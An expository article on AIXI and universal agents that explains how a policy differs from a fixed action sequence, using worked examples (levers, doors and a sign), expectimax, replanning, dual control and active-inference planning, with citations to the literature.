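# Policies and action sequences in AIXI and other universal agents

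## What are an agent, an environment, a history and a policy?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that maximises its expected reward in an unknown environment. It assumes only that the environment is computable, meaning that some computer program could generate its behaviour. Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. AIXI selects a policy, a rule that gives an action for every course events might take. A policy differs from a list of planned actions because the action it gives can depend on what has happened so far.

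Two people drive to the same airport. The first follows an action sequence, a written list of turns: left, right, right, left. The second follows a policy, a rule that picks a turn at each junction based on what she has seen on the way, including the queue at the bridge and a roadworks sign ten minutes earlier. On a quiet morning, both may take exactly the same turns. If a lorry blocks the second road, the first driver turns into it anyway, because the list doesn't depend on what the driver sees. The second driver's policy could in principle also be written down before she leaves, but it would be much longer, with an entry for every combination of things she might see.

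### The interaction cycle

In the theory of AIXI, agent and environment take turns. At step t the agent outputs an action a_t, and the environment returns a percept e_t = (o_t, r_t), made up of an observation o_t and a reward r_t. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives a limb movement as an example of an action and a camera image as an example of an observation. Each reward is a single number, and rewards can be very sparse. In his chess example, the reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The agent always chooses a_t before it receives e_t, so it chooses a_1 before it has received any percepts.

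Apart from the reward, the agent and the environment are symmetric, since each receives the other's output. In the 2000 paper, Hutter noted that the symmetry breaks only when part of the agent's input counts as "credit", his word at the time for reward. He put the credit in the agent's input because humans will eventually be part of the environment, and they want to tell the agent what is good rather than have the agent tell them.

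A history is the complete record of the exchange so far, h = a_1 e_1 … a_{t-1} e_{t-1}. We assume, as Leike and Hutter (2015) do in *On the Computability of AIXI*, that the set of actions A and the set of percepts E are finite. A history is then an element of (A × E)*, where the star means any finite number of repetitions, including zero. Zero repetitions give the empty history, which precedes the first action. The number of possible histories grows fast with their length. With three actions and ten percepts, there are 30 histories of one step, 900 of two, and about 590 trillion of ten.

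An environment is a function ν that takes a history and the agent's current action, and returns a probability for each possible next percept:

ν : (A × E)* × A → ΔE

Here ΔE is the set of probability distributions over percepts. A deterministic environment, such as a chess program that always gives the same reply to the same sequence of moves, assigns probability 1 to a single percept at each step. Because ν takes the whole history as input, percepts can depend on events far in the past, as with a bridge that closes permanently after its thousandth crossing. The definition also covers environments where the past has no effect, such as rolls of dice.

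The one restriction is that what the environment returns at step t may depend on the actions up to and including a_t, but not on later ones. Hutter calls an environment with this property chronological. Formally, let ν(e_1 … e_t ‖ a_1 a_2 …) be the probability that the environment produces those percepts when it receives those actions. If two infinite action sequences agree up to step t, a chronological environment gives e_1 … e_t the same probability under both, so the notation can omit the later actions. The environment may still predict later actions from earlier ones, as a traffic controller might anticipate a driver's next turn from her previous ones.

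The double bar marks the actions as inputs. An environment assigns probabilities to percepts but not to actions, so it is not a joint distribution over the two. Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), therefore replaces Hutter's word "conditional" for these objects with "contextual" to avoid confusion.

### Deterministic and stochastic policies

On the agent's side, the corresponding function is the policy. It takes a history and returns one action:

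π : (A × E)* → A

That is a deterministic policy. A stochastic policy has the type (A × E)* → ΔA. It returns a probability for each action, and the agent draws its action at random with those probabilities. For example, *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) constructs an agent called AIQI that takes the action with the highest estimated value with probability 1 − τ. Otherwise, it picks uniformly among all actions, which keeps it exploring.

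A policy and an environment together fix the probability of every history. One multiplies their contributions in the order in which they occur, writing h_t for the history before step t:

ν^π(a_1 e_1 … a_t e_t) = π(a_1) ν(e_1 | a_1) × … × π(a_t | h_t) ν(e_t | h_t a_t)

Suppose the driver's policy is to turn left first, then right if the left-hand road is blocked. The road is blocked with probability 0.3, and the right turn then gets her to the airport with probability 0.9. The history "left, blocked, right, arrived" has probability 1 × 0.3 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.27, where the two 1s come from the policy. If she chose each turn by tossing a fair coin, both 1s would become 0.5 and the probability would fall to 0.0675.

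AIXI's policy is deterministic, as Aslanides notes in *AIXIjs*, a website that demonstrates AIXI and its relatives. Choosing randomly between actions gains nothing over taking the best one, because the expected total reward of a random choice is an average of the expected total rewards of those actions, and an average never exceeds the largest value in it. If two actions tie for best, either will do. From here on, "policy" means a deterministic policy, and "stochastic policy" means one that randomises.

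A deterministic policy and the percepts together determine the agent's past actions, so π could take the percepts alone as input. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, notes that substituting the earlier actions one after another removes the dependence on them. But a policy defined on full histories also has entries for situations it would never bring about. The driver's document, for example, has instructions for what to do after a right turn at the first junction, even though the instruction there is to turn left. Those entries matter for judging whether a policy is still the best one from the middle of a history onward.

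### Programs as environments

No agent can prepare for anything whatsoever, so Hutter requires the unknown environment to be computable. A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer in which a head moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a finite table of rules. With enough tape and time, it can calculate whatever an ordinary computer can. A universal Turing machine takes the program of any other Turing machine as input and runs it. An environment is computable if some program can read the history and the current action and compute the next percept or, if the environment is random, the probabilities of the possible percepts.

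In the 2000 paper, the agent and the environment are both Turing machines, and each machine's output tape is the other's input tape. In each cycle the agent's machine writes an action, the environment's machine reads it and writes a percept, and the agent's machine reads that percept. The chronological condition here means that a reading head must always stay behind the writing head on the same tape, since a symbol must be written before it can be read. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot access, so the agent learns about the environment only through percepts.

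Assuming that the environment is computable probably excludes very little. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) reason that if a Turing machine can simulate every physical process that uses finite resources, then the computable environments include every environment that could physically exist. They call that premise widely accepted but not undisputed. For example, Roger Penrose has proposed that understanding consciousness may require new physics, which might not be computable.

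### Solomonoff's weights

This still leaves infinitely many candidate environments, and the agent has to start by giving each of them some weight. Hutter adapted the weights from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 worked on a simpler problem with no actions in it, that of predicting how a sequence of symbols will continue. Solomonoff gave a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^(-ℓ). The number comes from coin flips. If somebody fills the input tape of a universal machine by tossing a fair coin for each bit, then 2^(-ℓ) is the chance that the tape begins with that particular program. The probability that the machine's output begins with a string x is then a sum over programs:

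M(x) = the sum of 2^(-ℓ(p)) over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

("Minimal" means that the program has no surplus bits at the end, so that the sum does not count the same run twice.)

Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, illustrate the idea with a string of one hundred 1s. A fair coin that writes the string directly produces it with probability 2^(-100), about 10^(-30), the same as any other string of that length. Yet nobody who saw the string would believe a coin had written it. If the coin instead writes a program, and "print 1 a hundred times" takes, say, 30 bits, that program alone contributes 2^(-30) to the string's probability. This is about one in a billion, some 10^21 times the probability of writing the string directly. A string with no pattern does not become more probable in this way, because its shortest program is about as long as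 the string.

Hutter and his co-authors trace the weighting to two old principles. Epicurus held that one should keep every hypothesis consistent with the data, and every program starts with a positive weight. Occam's razor favours the simplest hypothesis, and each additional bit halves a program's weight, so a program ten bits longer counts for about a thousandth as much.

The better argument for the weights is a theorem that Solomonoff published in 1978. Suppose a computable probability distribution generates an infinite sequence of bits, and let K be the length of the shortest program for that distribution. The expected squared errors of Solomonoff's predictions, added up over the whole sequence, come to at most K × (ln 2)/2. For a source with a 1,000-bit program, that is about 347. Because the total is finite, the expected squared errors approach zero, even if the predictor does not know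 the source.

Hutter extended prediction to action by letting the programs take the agent's actions as an additional input. A program q receives a_1 … a_m and outputs e_1 … e_m, and it is ruled out as soon as its output contradicts the history. Random environments need no separate treatment, because each behaves like a weighted mixture of deterministic ones.

Program lengths depend on the choice of universal machine. Any universal machine can run another's programs through an interpreter of fixed size, so changing the machine adds at most a constant to the lengths. In prediction, this only raises the bound on the total error by a constant, but for an agent that acts, a bad choice of machine can do permanent damage. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the "dogmatic prior", a set of weights that Leike and Hutter constructed in 2015. Under these weights, the agent starts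 out strongly believing that any departure from some arbitrary policy will bring zero reward forever. It may therefore never depart from the policy, and so never find out that the belief was false.

### What AIXI is for

AIXI is the policy with the highest expected total reward, with the expectation taken over all computable environments. Each environment starts with a weight assigned in Solomonoff's manner, and the history then adjusts that weight.

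Hutter meant AIXI as a definition of optimal behaviour, and no program can compute it exactly. In his 2003 introduction he argued that artificial intelligence lacked such a definition, and that unlimited computing power would not supply one. Perfect chess would be trivial for a machine with unlimited power, which could search every line of play to the end, but driving a car would not be, because it is hard even to state what the best possible driving is. AIXI defines the best behaviour in such cases as whatever earns the most expected reward under the weights. By 2012 Hutter was describing AIXI as "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". He has also described the theory as free of adjustable parameters. This slightly overstates the case, because in the 2012 article the reader must choose the sets of actions and percepts, a universal machine and a lifetime before the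 formula determines what the agent does.

Hutter gave the full treatment in his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). Hutter, Quarel and Catt later published a 500-page textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

*From AGI to ASI* is the most useful guide to the current standing of the AIXI framework. Genewein and colleagues, nearly all of them at Google DeepMind, call it "our current best understood formal asymptotic limit of machine intelligence". They describe AIXI as optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward when averaged over all computable environments with Solomonoff's weights. It does not earn the highest reward in every environment, and a more specialised algorithm may beat it on a particular set of tasks. They concede that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI and that practical algorithms which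 scale remain elusive. They liken it to thermodynamics, which does not tell anyone how to build a modern combustion engine. Hutter and Shane Legg, who helped to develop the theory, are among the paper's fourteen authors, so its praise is not independent and its concessions deserve more weight.

Researchers elsewhere treat AIXI similarly. Kim and Lee, at KAIST in South Korea, call it a foundational theoretical model and note that it is uncomputable. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) takes it as the definition of a universally intelligent agent.

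AIXI considers only computable environments, but no program can compute AIXI, so it cannot represent a world that contains itself or another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the framework to agents that are part of their environment and share it with similar agents.

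## How does a policy differ from a sequence of actions?

An action sequence is a policy that ignores its percepts. For any list a_1 a_2 … a_m, there is a policy that gives a_1 at the empty history, a_2 at every history of one step, a_3 at every history of two steps, and so on, so it takes the same actions as the list. The set of policies therefore includes every action sequence, and the best policy is at least as good as the best sequence. The driver with a policy could always follow the other driver's list of turns, and she would lose nothing by doing so if she never saw anything useful on the road.

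Engineers call an action sequence an open-loop plan and a policy a closed-loop plan, but not every field makes this distinction. Active inference is a framework that treats choosing actions as a form of statistical inference. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, warn that papers on active inference often use "policy" for a probability distribution over action sequences, which is not what AIXI chooses.

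### The order of maximising and averaging

Suppose that rewards count up to a fixed last step m, the agent's lifetime. The best action sequence in an environment ν has the value

max_{a_1 … a_m} Σ_{e_1 … e_m} (r_1 + … + r_m) ν(e_1 … e_m ‖ a_1 … a_m)

and the best policy has the value

max_{a_1} Σ_{e_1} max_{a_2} Σ_{e_2} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_1 + … + r_m) ν(e_1 … e_m ‖ a_1 … a_m)

Both expressions use the same numbers, a reward total and a probability for each pairing of an action string with a percept string. They differ only in the order of maximising and averaging. In the first, the agent fixes all m actions and then averages over the percepts. In the second, the maximum over a_2 is inside the sum over e_1, so the agent chooses a_2 separately for each value of e_1. Alternating between maximising and averaging in this way is called expectimax.

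*Optimality and Suboptimality of MPPI Control in Stochastic and Deterministic Settings* (Homburger, Messerer and colleagues, 2025) states the same pair of problems for a controller that minimises a cost, with minima in place of the maxima. The paper calls the closed-loop version the ideal problem and treats the open-loop version as one to solve when the ideal problem is too hard. Hutter defines AIXI with the closed-loop version and adds that the maxima and sums must follow chronological order, because each percept depends on the actions before it and each action depends on the percepts before it.

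The inequality between the two values comes from a general fact: the average of maxima is at least the maximum of averages. Let f(a, e) be the payoff of action a after percept e, and let p(e) be the probability of e. Then

Σ_e p(e) max_a f(a, e) ≥ max_a Σ_e p(e) f(a, e)

The proof starts with any single action b. For every percept e, the best action's payoff is at least as high as b's, so max_a f(a, e) ≥ f(b, e). Averaging over e preserves the inequality, so the left-hand side is at least b's average payoff. This holds for every b, so the left-hand side is at least the highest average payoff of any single action, which is the right-hand side.

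By the inequality, moving the maximum over a_2 to the left of the sum over e_1 in the expression for the best policy's value either lowers the value or leaves it unchanged. The same is true of moving the maximum over a_3 past the sums over e_2 and e_1, and so on up to a_m. All the maxima then stand in front of all the sums, which gives the value of the best sequence. The argument requires a chronological environment, so that the probability of e_1 does not depend on a_2 and can serve as the fixed weight p(e) while a_2 varies.

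The proof also shows that moving a maximum past a sum loses value unless one action is best after every percept that might occur.

### Two levers

An agent can pull one of two levers at each of 10 steps. One lever always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The agent sees only its reward after each pull.

If the sequence is fixed in advance, a pull of either lever pays with probability 1/2. All 1,024 sequences therefore earn 5 on average, but some are riskier than others. Ten pulls on the left earn either 10 or 0, while five on each side earn exactly 5 whichever lever is good.

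By contrast, the policy "pull left, and switch permanently if the first pull gives no reward" earns 10 if the left lever is the good one and 9 if it is not. The average is 9.5. No policy can do better, because the first pull comes before any percept and so earns 0.5 on average, and the other nine pulls can earn at most 9.

The inequality accounts for the whole difference. After the first pull, the best continuation is worth 9 whether or not the left lever paid, so the average of the maxima is 9. A sequence must use the same continuation in both cases, and any such continuation earns 4.5 on average, so the maximum of the averages is 4.5. Adding 0.5 for the first pull gives 9.5 for the policy and 5 for the sequence. Over m steps the values are m − 1/2 and m/2, so the first percept is worth more when the agent has more steps left to use it.

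The policy earns more on average, but not in every case. If the right-hand lever is the good one, the sequence that pulls it ten times earns 10, while the policy earns only 9.

### When the first action changes

With the levers, it makes no difference which one the agent tries first. In other problems, planning with sequences leads to the wrong first action. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives an example from *Online Planning* (Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray, 2022). The agent makes two moves, each either up or down. If it first goes down, it gets a reward of 20 whatever it does next. If it first goes up, it lands in one of two places with equal probability. In one of them, going up gives a reward of 30 and going down gives 0. In the other, these rewards are swapped.

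There are four action sequences:

- Up, up: 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15
- Up, down: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 30 = 15
- Down, up: 20
- Down, down: 20

The best sequence starts with down and earns 20. Under the best policy, the agent goes up, observes where it has landed and picks the rewarded move, which earns 30 every time. An agent that goes down first never reaches the fork, so later planning cannot recover the 10 it has given up.

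Nuijten and de Vries describe a more familiar case. An agent can take a short route, which has an obstacle in either its left or its right passage, or a longer, safe route. An agent that plans with sequences scores "enter, then left" and "enter, then right" as separate plans, each of which may run into the obstacle. An agent that plans with policies can consider "enter, then take whichever passage is open". This raises the value of entering, which the agent must decide on before it knows where the obstacle is.

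They also tested the point in a simulated maze. Five of its locations form a ring, and the goal is one of two particular locations on the ring. A cue shows the agent which one, but after visiting the cue the agent lands at a random place on the ring. In the version with reliable moves, the reward is 1 for ending at the goal, −1 for ending elsewhere on the ring, and 0.33 for taking a safe exit.

A fixed sequence of actions cannot make use of the cue. After the random landing, any fixed set of moves leaves the agent equally likely to be at each of the five locations, so its average reward is 1/5 − 4/5 = −0.6. A policy can use both the cue and the landing place to reach the goal every time. Consistent with this, when Nuijten and de Vries prevented planned actions from depending on future states, the agent could not use the information to reach the goal reliably. Two methods that allowed this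 dependence and also gave the agent an incentive to seek information solved the maze.

Their methods needed a separate term for that incentive, because without it the agents did not seek out the cue. An exact expectimax calculation does not need this term, because the sum over e_1 in the value of the best policy already includes the gain from every better choice that the first action's percept will make possible.

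### When a sequence is as good as a policy

In the first model of his 2003 introduction, Hutter assumes that the environment is a deterministic program q and that the agent knows which program it is. A policy p and a program q then produce exactly one history. Running them together in advance gives a list of p's actions, and following that list earns the same reward as following p. The best sequence is therefore as good as the best policy. In the formula, each sum over percepts has a single non-zero term, so the order of maximizing and averaging doesn't matter. Hutter concedes that the assumption is unrealistic and that it has "trivialized everything".

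His next model replaces the known program with a probability distribution over programs. He points out that this can mean either that the environment is random or that it is deterministic and the agent doesn't know which program is running. The formula is the same under both readings, so the best policy can again be worth more than the best sequence, even if nothing in the world is random. In the lever example, both possible environments are deterministic, and an agent that knew which one it was in could write down a sequence worth 10. An agent that doesn't know gets 5 from its best sequence and 9.5 from its best policy.

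A policy can outperform a fixed sequence of actions even when transitions are deterministic. In the usual T-maze, a standard test, a cue shows the agent which of two arms holds the reward. The agent's moves have certain results, but at the start it does not know which arm holds the reward. The policy "read the cue, then take that arm" succeeds every time, while the fixed sequence "read the cue, then go left" succeeds half the time. Nuijten and de Vries's reason for not using the T-maze, that deterministic transitions do not separate fixed sequences from plans that respond to events, is therefore too broad as stated.

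The gap narrows as the agent's knowledge improves. Suppose the left lever is the good one with probability p, where p is at least 1/2. The best sequence pulls left throughout and earns 10p. The best policy also starts on the left, switches if that lever turns out to be the bad one, and earns 9 + p. At p = 0.9 the values are 9 and 9.9, at p = 0.99 they are 9.9 and 9.99, and at p = 1 both are 10. Homburger and colleagues cite a related result from control engineering. For smooth problems without constraints, a plan that ignores the noise is close to the ideal closed-loop solution when the noise is small.

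A sequence is also sufficient if the percepts carry no information. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2011) studies teams of agents that see only part of their surroundings, and notes that agents who always receive the same empty observation can only follow an open-loop plan. Those agents do not see their rewards either. AIXI's percepts include the reward, so this case is rarer for AIXI, but it can still arise. If the levers gave no reward until step 10 and then gave the whole total, the agent would learn nothing before its last pull, and the best policy would earn 5, like every sequence.

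### The action string in AIXI's formula

AIXI applies expectimax to a weighted sum of programs. At the start of its life it takes the action a_1 that attains the outermost maximum in

max_{a_1} Σ_{e_1} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_1 + … + r_m) Σ_{q : q(a_1 … a_m) = e_1 … e_m} 2^(-ℓ(q))

The last sum runs over the programs that output e_1 … e_m when they receive a_1 … a_m as input, each with its Solomonoff weight. Because every program here receives a complete string of actions, the formula can give the mistaken impression that AIXI searches for the best string. The standard labels add to this impression. For example, *AIXI Tutorial Part II* (Aslanides and Everitt, 2018) labels the corresponding part of its formula as the likelihood of the percepts "given action sequence".

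The label is correct, but each branch of the calculation has its own action sequence. The maximum that determines a_2 is inside the sum over e_1, so a_2 can take one value when e_1 is a payment and another when it is not. By the time the calculation reaches the innermost sum, it has fixed a particular string of percepts, and the actions are the ones that go with those percepts.

The levers show this in three steps. Let q_L be the program in which the left lever pays and q_R the program in which the right one does. After a first pull on the left, the best policy has two branches that can occur:

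| Percepts on the branch | Actions on the branch | Output of q_L for these actions | Output of q_R for these actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | left, left, left | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | left, right, right | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |

Only q_L outputs the correct percepts on the first branch, and only q_R does on the second, so each branch gets its weight from one program. The calculation gives both programs both strings, but each program contributes only on the branch it would actually produce. Under this policy, q_L leads to three left pulls and q_R to one left and two right.

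In his formula for the value of an arbitrary policy p, Hutter replaces the action string with the output of p on the percepts received so far. This makes explicit that the actions depend on the percepts and that the agent chooses the function p.

### Counting sequences and policies

With |A| possible actions there are |A|^m action sequences of m steps. To count policies, count the situations in which a policy has to give an action. With |E| possible percepts, there is one situation before the first action, |E| before the second, |E|² before the third, and so on. The total is

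1 + |E| + |E|² + … + |E|^(m−1) = (|E|^m − 1) / (|E| − 1)

In each situation the policy can give any of the |A| actions, so the number of policies is

|A|^((|E|^m − 1) / (|E| − 1))

Aras, Dutech and Charpillet (2007), in *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps*, count policies by drawing each one as a tree, with an action at each node and a branch for each percept. For two percepts and three steps, the tree has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 nodes, so two actions give 2^7 = 128 policies. Of these, 8 are action sequences because their trees have the same action at every node of a level.

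This count distinguishes situations by their percepts alone, which is enough for a deterministic policy. Oliehoek and colleagues also count the policies defined on full histories, many of which behave identically. With two actions, two percepts and three steps, there are 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 histories and therefore 2^21 policies, about two million. Each policy can reach only 7 of the 21 histories when it runs from the start, so the actions it assigns to the other 14 don't affect its behaviour. As a result, 2^14 = 16,384 policies produce each of the 128 behaviours.

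For two actions and two percepts, the numbers are:

| Steps | Action sequences | Policies that behave differently | Policies on full histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| 3 | 8 | 128 | 2,097,152 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2^1023 | 2^349,525 |

With a single step, a policy and an action sequence are equivalent, because no percept arrives before the only action. Each additional step doubles the number of sequences, but it squares the number of different behaviours and then doubles the result. Aras and colleagues call this growth doubly exponential, since the number of steps appears in an exponent inside an exponent. At ten steps there are 2^1023 different behaviours, a number with 308 digits.

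Expectimax avoids comparing all these policies one by one by choosing the action at each history separately, although its tree of histories also grows exponentially. The counts still explain why people plan with sequences even when they know that sequences are inferior. Kochenderfer and colleagues recommend open-loop planning when a problem has too many dimensions for closed-loop planning to be feasible. *Memory Bounded Open-Loop Planning in Large POMDPs using Thompson Sampling* (Phan, Friedrich and colleagues, 2019) says that open-loop search generally settles on suboptimal plans when the environment is random, but competes well when time or memory is too short for the larger search. *Open-loop POMDP Simplification and Safe Skipping of Replanning with Formal Performance Guarantees* (Kong and Indelman, 2026) combines open-loop and closed-loop planning within one plan and calculates bounds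 that guarantee its performance.

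## Is it enough to choose a new action sequence after every observation?

An agent can improve on a fixed list of actions by replanning. It works out the best action sequence, executes only the first action, receives a percept, and then works out the best sequence for the remaining steps. A driver who replans writes a new list of turns at every junction, using everything seen so far, and takes only the first turn.

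Control engineers call replanning after every observation open-loop feedback control. In 1964 Stuart Dreyfus called it "open loop optimal feedback", a name that *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes as misleading to modern readers, because the actions respond to what the agent observes. An agent that replans this way has an action for every history, so it follows a policy, but not necessarily the best one.

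### What replanning guarantees

Replanning earns at least as much on average as carrying out the original best sequence to the end. Lauri and Ritala (2015) state this as a theorem in *Planning for robotic exploration based on forward simulation*. The proof works backwards from the last step. Let S(h) be the expected remaining reward of the best action sequence from history h, and let R(h) be the expected remaining reward of replanning from h. The claim is that R(h) ≥ S(h) for every h.

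With one step left, the fixed plan and the replanner choose the same action, so their values are equal. Now suppose the claim holds for all histories one step longer than h, and let a, b, c, … be the best sequence at h. The replanner also starts with a. After a percept e, the original plan continues with b, c, …, which is worth at most S(hae), the value of the best sequence from that point. By assumption, S(hae) is at most R(hae), the replanner's value. The replanner therefore does at least as well as the original plan after every percept, and so also on average.

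This is a weak guarantee. *Introduction to Approximate DP and Model Predictive Control* (2009), a chapter of lecture notes, credits the theorem to Dimitri Bertsekas's textbook but says it is not "terribly exciting", since a fixed sequence is often very bad when there are disturbances.

The proof also assumes that the agent averages over everything it is unsure of. Certainty-equivalent control instead replaces each unknown with a single estimate, plans as if the estimate were true, and estimates again after the next observation. According to the same notes, this can do strictly worse than a fixed action sequence. The proof further assumes that every new plan ends at the same step, so it does not cover an agent with a sliding horizon.

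Replanning is sometimes as good as any policy. In the two-lever problem, the replanner learns from the first reward which lever is good, uses it in the next plan, and earns the optimal 9.5. Replanning also does well when there is little noise. *On the Optimal Feedback Law in Stochastic Optimal Nonlinear Control* (Mohamed, Chakravorty and colleagues, 2020) found that repeatedly solving a noise-free planning problem from the current state comes within order ε⁴ of the optimal policy, where ε measures the noise. Halving ε should therefore shrink the loss about sixteenfold.

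### Two doors and a sign

An agent has 10 steps and stands in front of two doors. Behind one it will receive a reward of 1 per step, and behind the other 0. Each door is equally likely to be the good one, and the agent can't come back out. A sign names the good door, but reading it takes one step and gives no reward.

A planner over action sequences compares these options:

- Go through either door now: 10 × 0.5 = 5
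- Read the sign, then go left: 9 × 0.5 = 4.5
- Read the sign, then go right: 9 × 0.5 = 4.5

The replanner therefore goes through a door without reading the sign. It can replan afterwards but cannot undo the choice, so it earns 5 on average, no more than the fixed sequence. The best policy reads the sign, takes the door it indicates and earns 9.

If the replanner were forced to read the sign, it would then make a new plan, go through the correct door and earn 9. Its mistake is to value reading at 4.5, because it assumes that it will go through a door chosen before reading. The same mistake does no harm with the levers, because either first pull reveals the answer with no extra loss of reward.

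Expectimax assigns the correct value to reading the sign. The sign says "left" or "right" with equal probability, and the best continuation is worth 9 in both cases, so reading it is worth 9. AIXI compares policies this way, and with these odds it would read the sign.

The value of information is the difference between what an agent can expect to earn with it and without it. If the sign took no time to read, this would be 10 − 5 = 5, so the agent should read it if reading takes fewer than five steps. An unreliable sign can also be worth reading. If it is right with probability q, an agent that follows it can expect to earn 9q, which is more than 5 when q is above 5/9. The replanner never reads the sign, however quick to read or reliable it is, because in a plan that fixes every action in advance, reading only shortens the time behind a door.

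The loss grows with the agent's lifetime. Over m steps the best policy earns m − 1 and the replanner earns m/2, so a long-lived replanner loses almost half the reward it could have earned. Lauri and Ritala give a general upper bound on the loss, but it is very loose. For undiscounted rewards, the bound is the number of steps multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward, and it holds for any two policies. In the doors example the bound is 10, while the actual loss is 4.

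Replanning can also fail when there is no hidden fact to discover. In the earlier up-or-down problem, where chance decides the landing place only after the first move, a replanner still goes down and gets 20 instead of 30. A planner over sequences gives no value to being able to choose later actions based on what it sees. It may learn a great deal by accident, but unless a designer adds a reward for information, it won't give up reward now to learn something that would bring more reward later. An agent that compares policies can recognize when doing so is worthwhile.

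### Probing

Control engineers have studied this problem for decades under the name of dual control. Alexander Feldbaum pointed out that an action can change both the system and what the controller will know about it. Choosing an action partly to learn about the system is called probing.

Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, distinguish "feedback" control, which uses past measurements, from "closed-loop" control, which also accounts for future measurements. In their terms, replanning is feedback control but not closed-loop.

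They compared several controllers on a small problem. A constant push drives a quantity away from zero, and the controller has two chances to push back. The strength and even the direction of its input's effect are unknown. In one of seven cases, the initial estimate of this strength was zero. The replanner therefore calculated that pushing would have no benefit, so it did nothing at the first step, got no information about its input's effect, and did nothing again at the second. Its average cost over 10,000 simulated runs was 24.10. The best policy made a first push of 1.67 and had a cost of 17.60.

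In the other six cases the initial estimate was not zero, so the replanner used its input to control the system and learned the input's strength as a by-product. Its cost was within 0.5% of the optimum in five of these cases and about 5% above it in the sixth. Bar-Shalom and Tse attribute these results to this "accidental learning" and the short horizon.

Learning by accident can also stop. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* explains that a cautious controller takes smaller actions when it is less certain of their effects. It learns less from these, so it may stay uncertain indefinitely.

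A recent result shows how much this can cost over a long run. Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations*, analyse a system in which small actions produce weak observations. A controller that believes the system is close to its target acts gently, and so it sees very little. The outcome depends on a number q, which measures how strongly the information from certainty-equivalent control improves later observations:

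- When q is small, no policy improves on the best fixed sequence by more than a bounded amount, however long the run.
- In an intermediate range, certainty-equivalent control still gains only a bounded amount, but a policy that occasionally probes gains in proportion to the number of steps.
- When q is large, certainty-equivalent control also gains in proportion to the number of steps.

By their formulas, the best action sequence from any state of knowledge begins with the action that certainty-equivalent control would take. Replanning and certainty-equivalent control therefore behave identically in this system, and the result for the intermediate range applies to both. In the classical version of the problem, where actions don't affect the quality of observations, both methods are optimal.

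### "Policies" in active inference

A standard way to choose actions in active inference is to score them by expected free energy, which combines how well the predicted outcomes match the agent's preferences with a bonus for information. The usual formula scores one fixed sequence of future actions at a time. The field often calls such a sequence a policy, and an agent that selects a new sequence after every observation is a replanner.

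The information bonus, or epistemic value, is closely related to probing. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) argues that, for agents with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise, adding epistemic value is the same as adding Feldbaum's second effect.

A bonus for gaining information can make a replanner read the sign. Any bonus above 0.5 raises the value of "read, then a fixed door" from 4.5 to more than 5, and after reading, the agent makes a new plan and takes the right door. But the bonus doesn't depend on what the information is useful for, so a sign with one bit of news about tomorrow's weather would earn the same bonus. Rewarding information makes more sense when information is the goal, as in Lauri and Ritala's work on exploring robots, which includes the expected information gain in the reward and then uses replanning.

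In Nuijten and de Vries's maze, adding a bonus and replanning at every step was not enough to reach the goal reliably. Two methods with the same bonus visited the cue in all 100 episodes, but the one whose planned actions could depend on future states reached the goal in 98% of them, and the other in 1%. Standard expected free energy planning, which scores fixed action sequences, reached it in 12%. Sophisticated Inference, a variant of active inference that searches a tree of possible observations, reached it in 95%.

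Nuijten and de Vries conclude that the failing agents updated their beliefs as real observations arrived but had no way to let possible later responses influence the current action. The comparison is clean, but because the maze was built to separate these two abilities, the percentages are weak evidence of how often the problem matters elsewhere.

### Bounding what a plan loses

Planning with every possible observation is expensive, and Kong and Indelman look for places where an agent can safely leave observations out. For each possible first action they calculate two values. The lower one comes from the best plan that ignores observations at chosen points. The upper one comes from the best plan that learns the true state of the world at chosen points, which is more than any real observation would reveal. The action's true value lies between the two:

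value ignoring observations ≤ true value ≤ value knowing the true state

If one action's lower bound is above the upper bounds of all the others, that action is optimal, and the agent doesn't need to calculate the true values. If the ranges overlap, the method puts some observations back and recomputes the bounds. The bounds tighten each time and reach the true values after finitely many rounds.

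In the door problem, the lower and upper bounds are both 5 for going through a door now, and 4.5 and 9 for reading the sign. These ranges overlap, so the method must restore the observation that follows reading. Both bounds for reading then become 9, so the method chooses to read the sign.

Kong and Indelman tested the method on a simulated robot that finds its way to a goal using noisy signals from beacons. Over 100 runs of ten steps, the method cut computing time from 345.9 to 20.66 seconds, a factor of 16.7, while the average return fell only from 12.64 to 12.50. A second version, which can stop at any time, achieved a return of 7.533 after 0.05 seconds of planning, while the standard planner needed 2.5 seconds to reach 7.456. These programs estimate the bounds by sampling, so the guarantee holds only with some probability.

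The same idea can show when replanning is unnecessary. Before acting, the agent calculates bounds on the value of each later action that hold whatever it observes in between. If one action is best in every case, the agent can take it without replanning.

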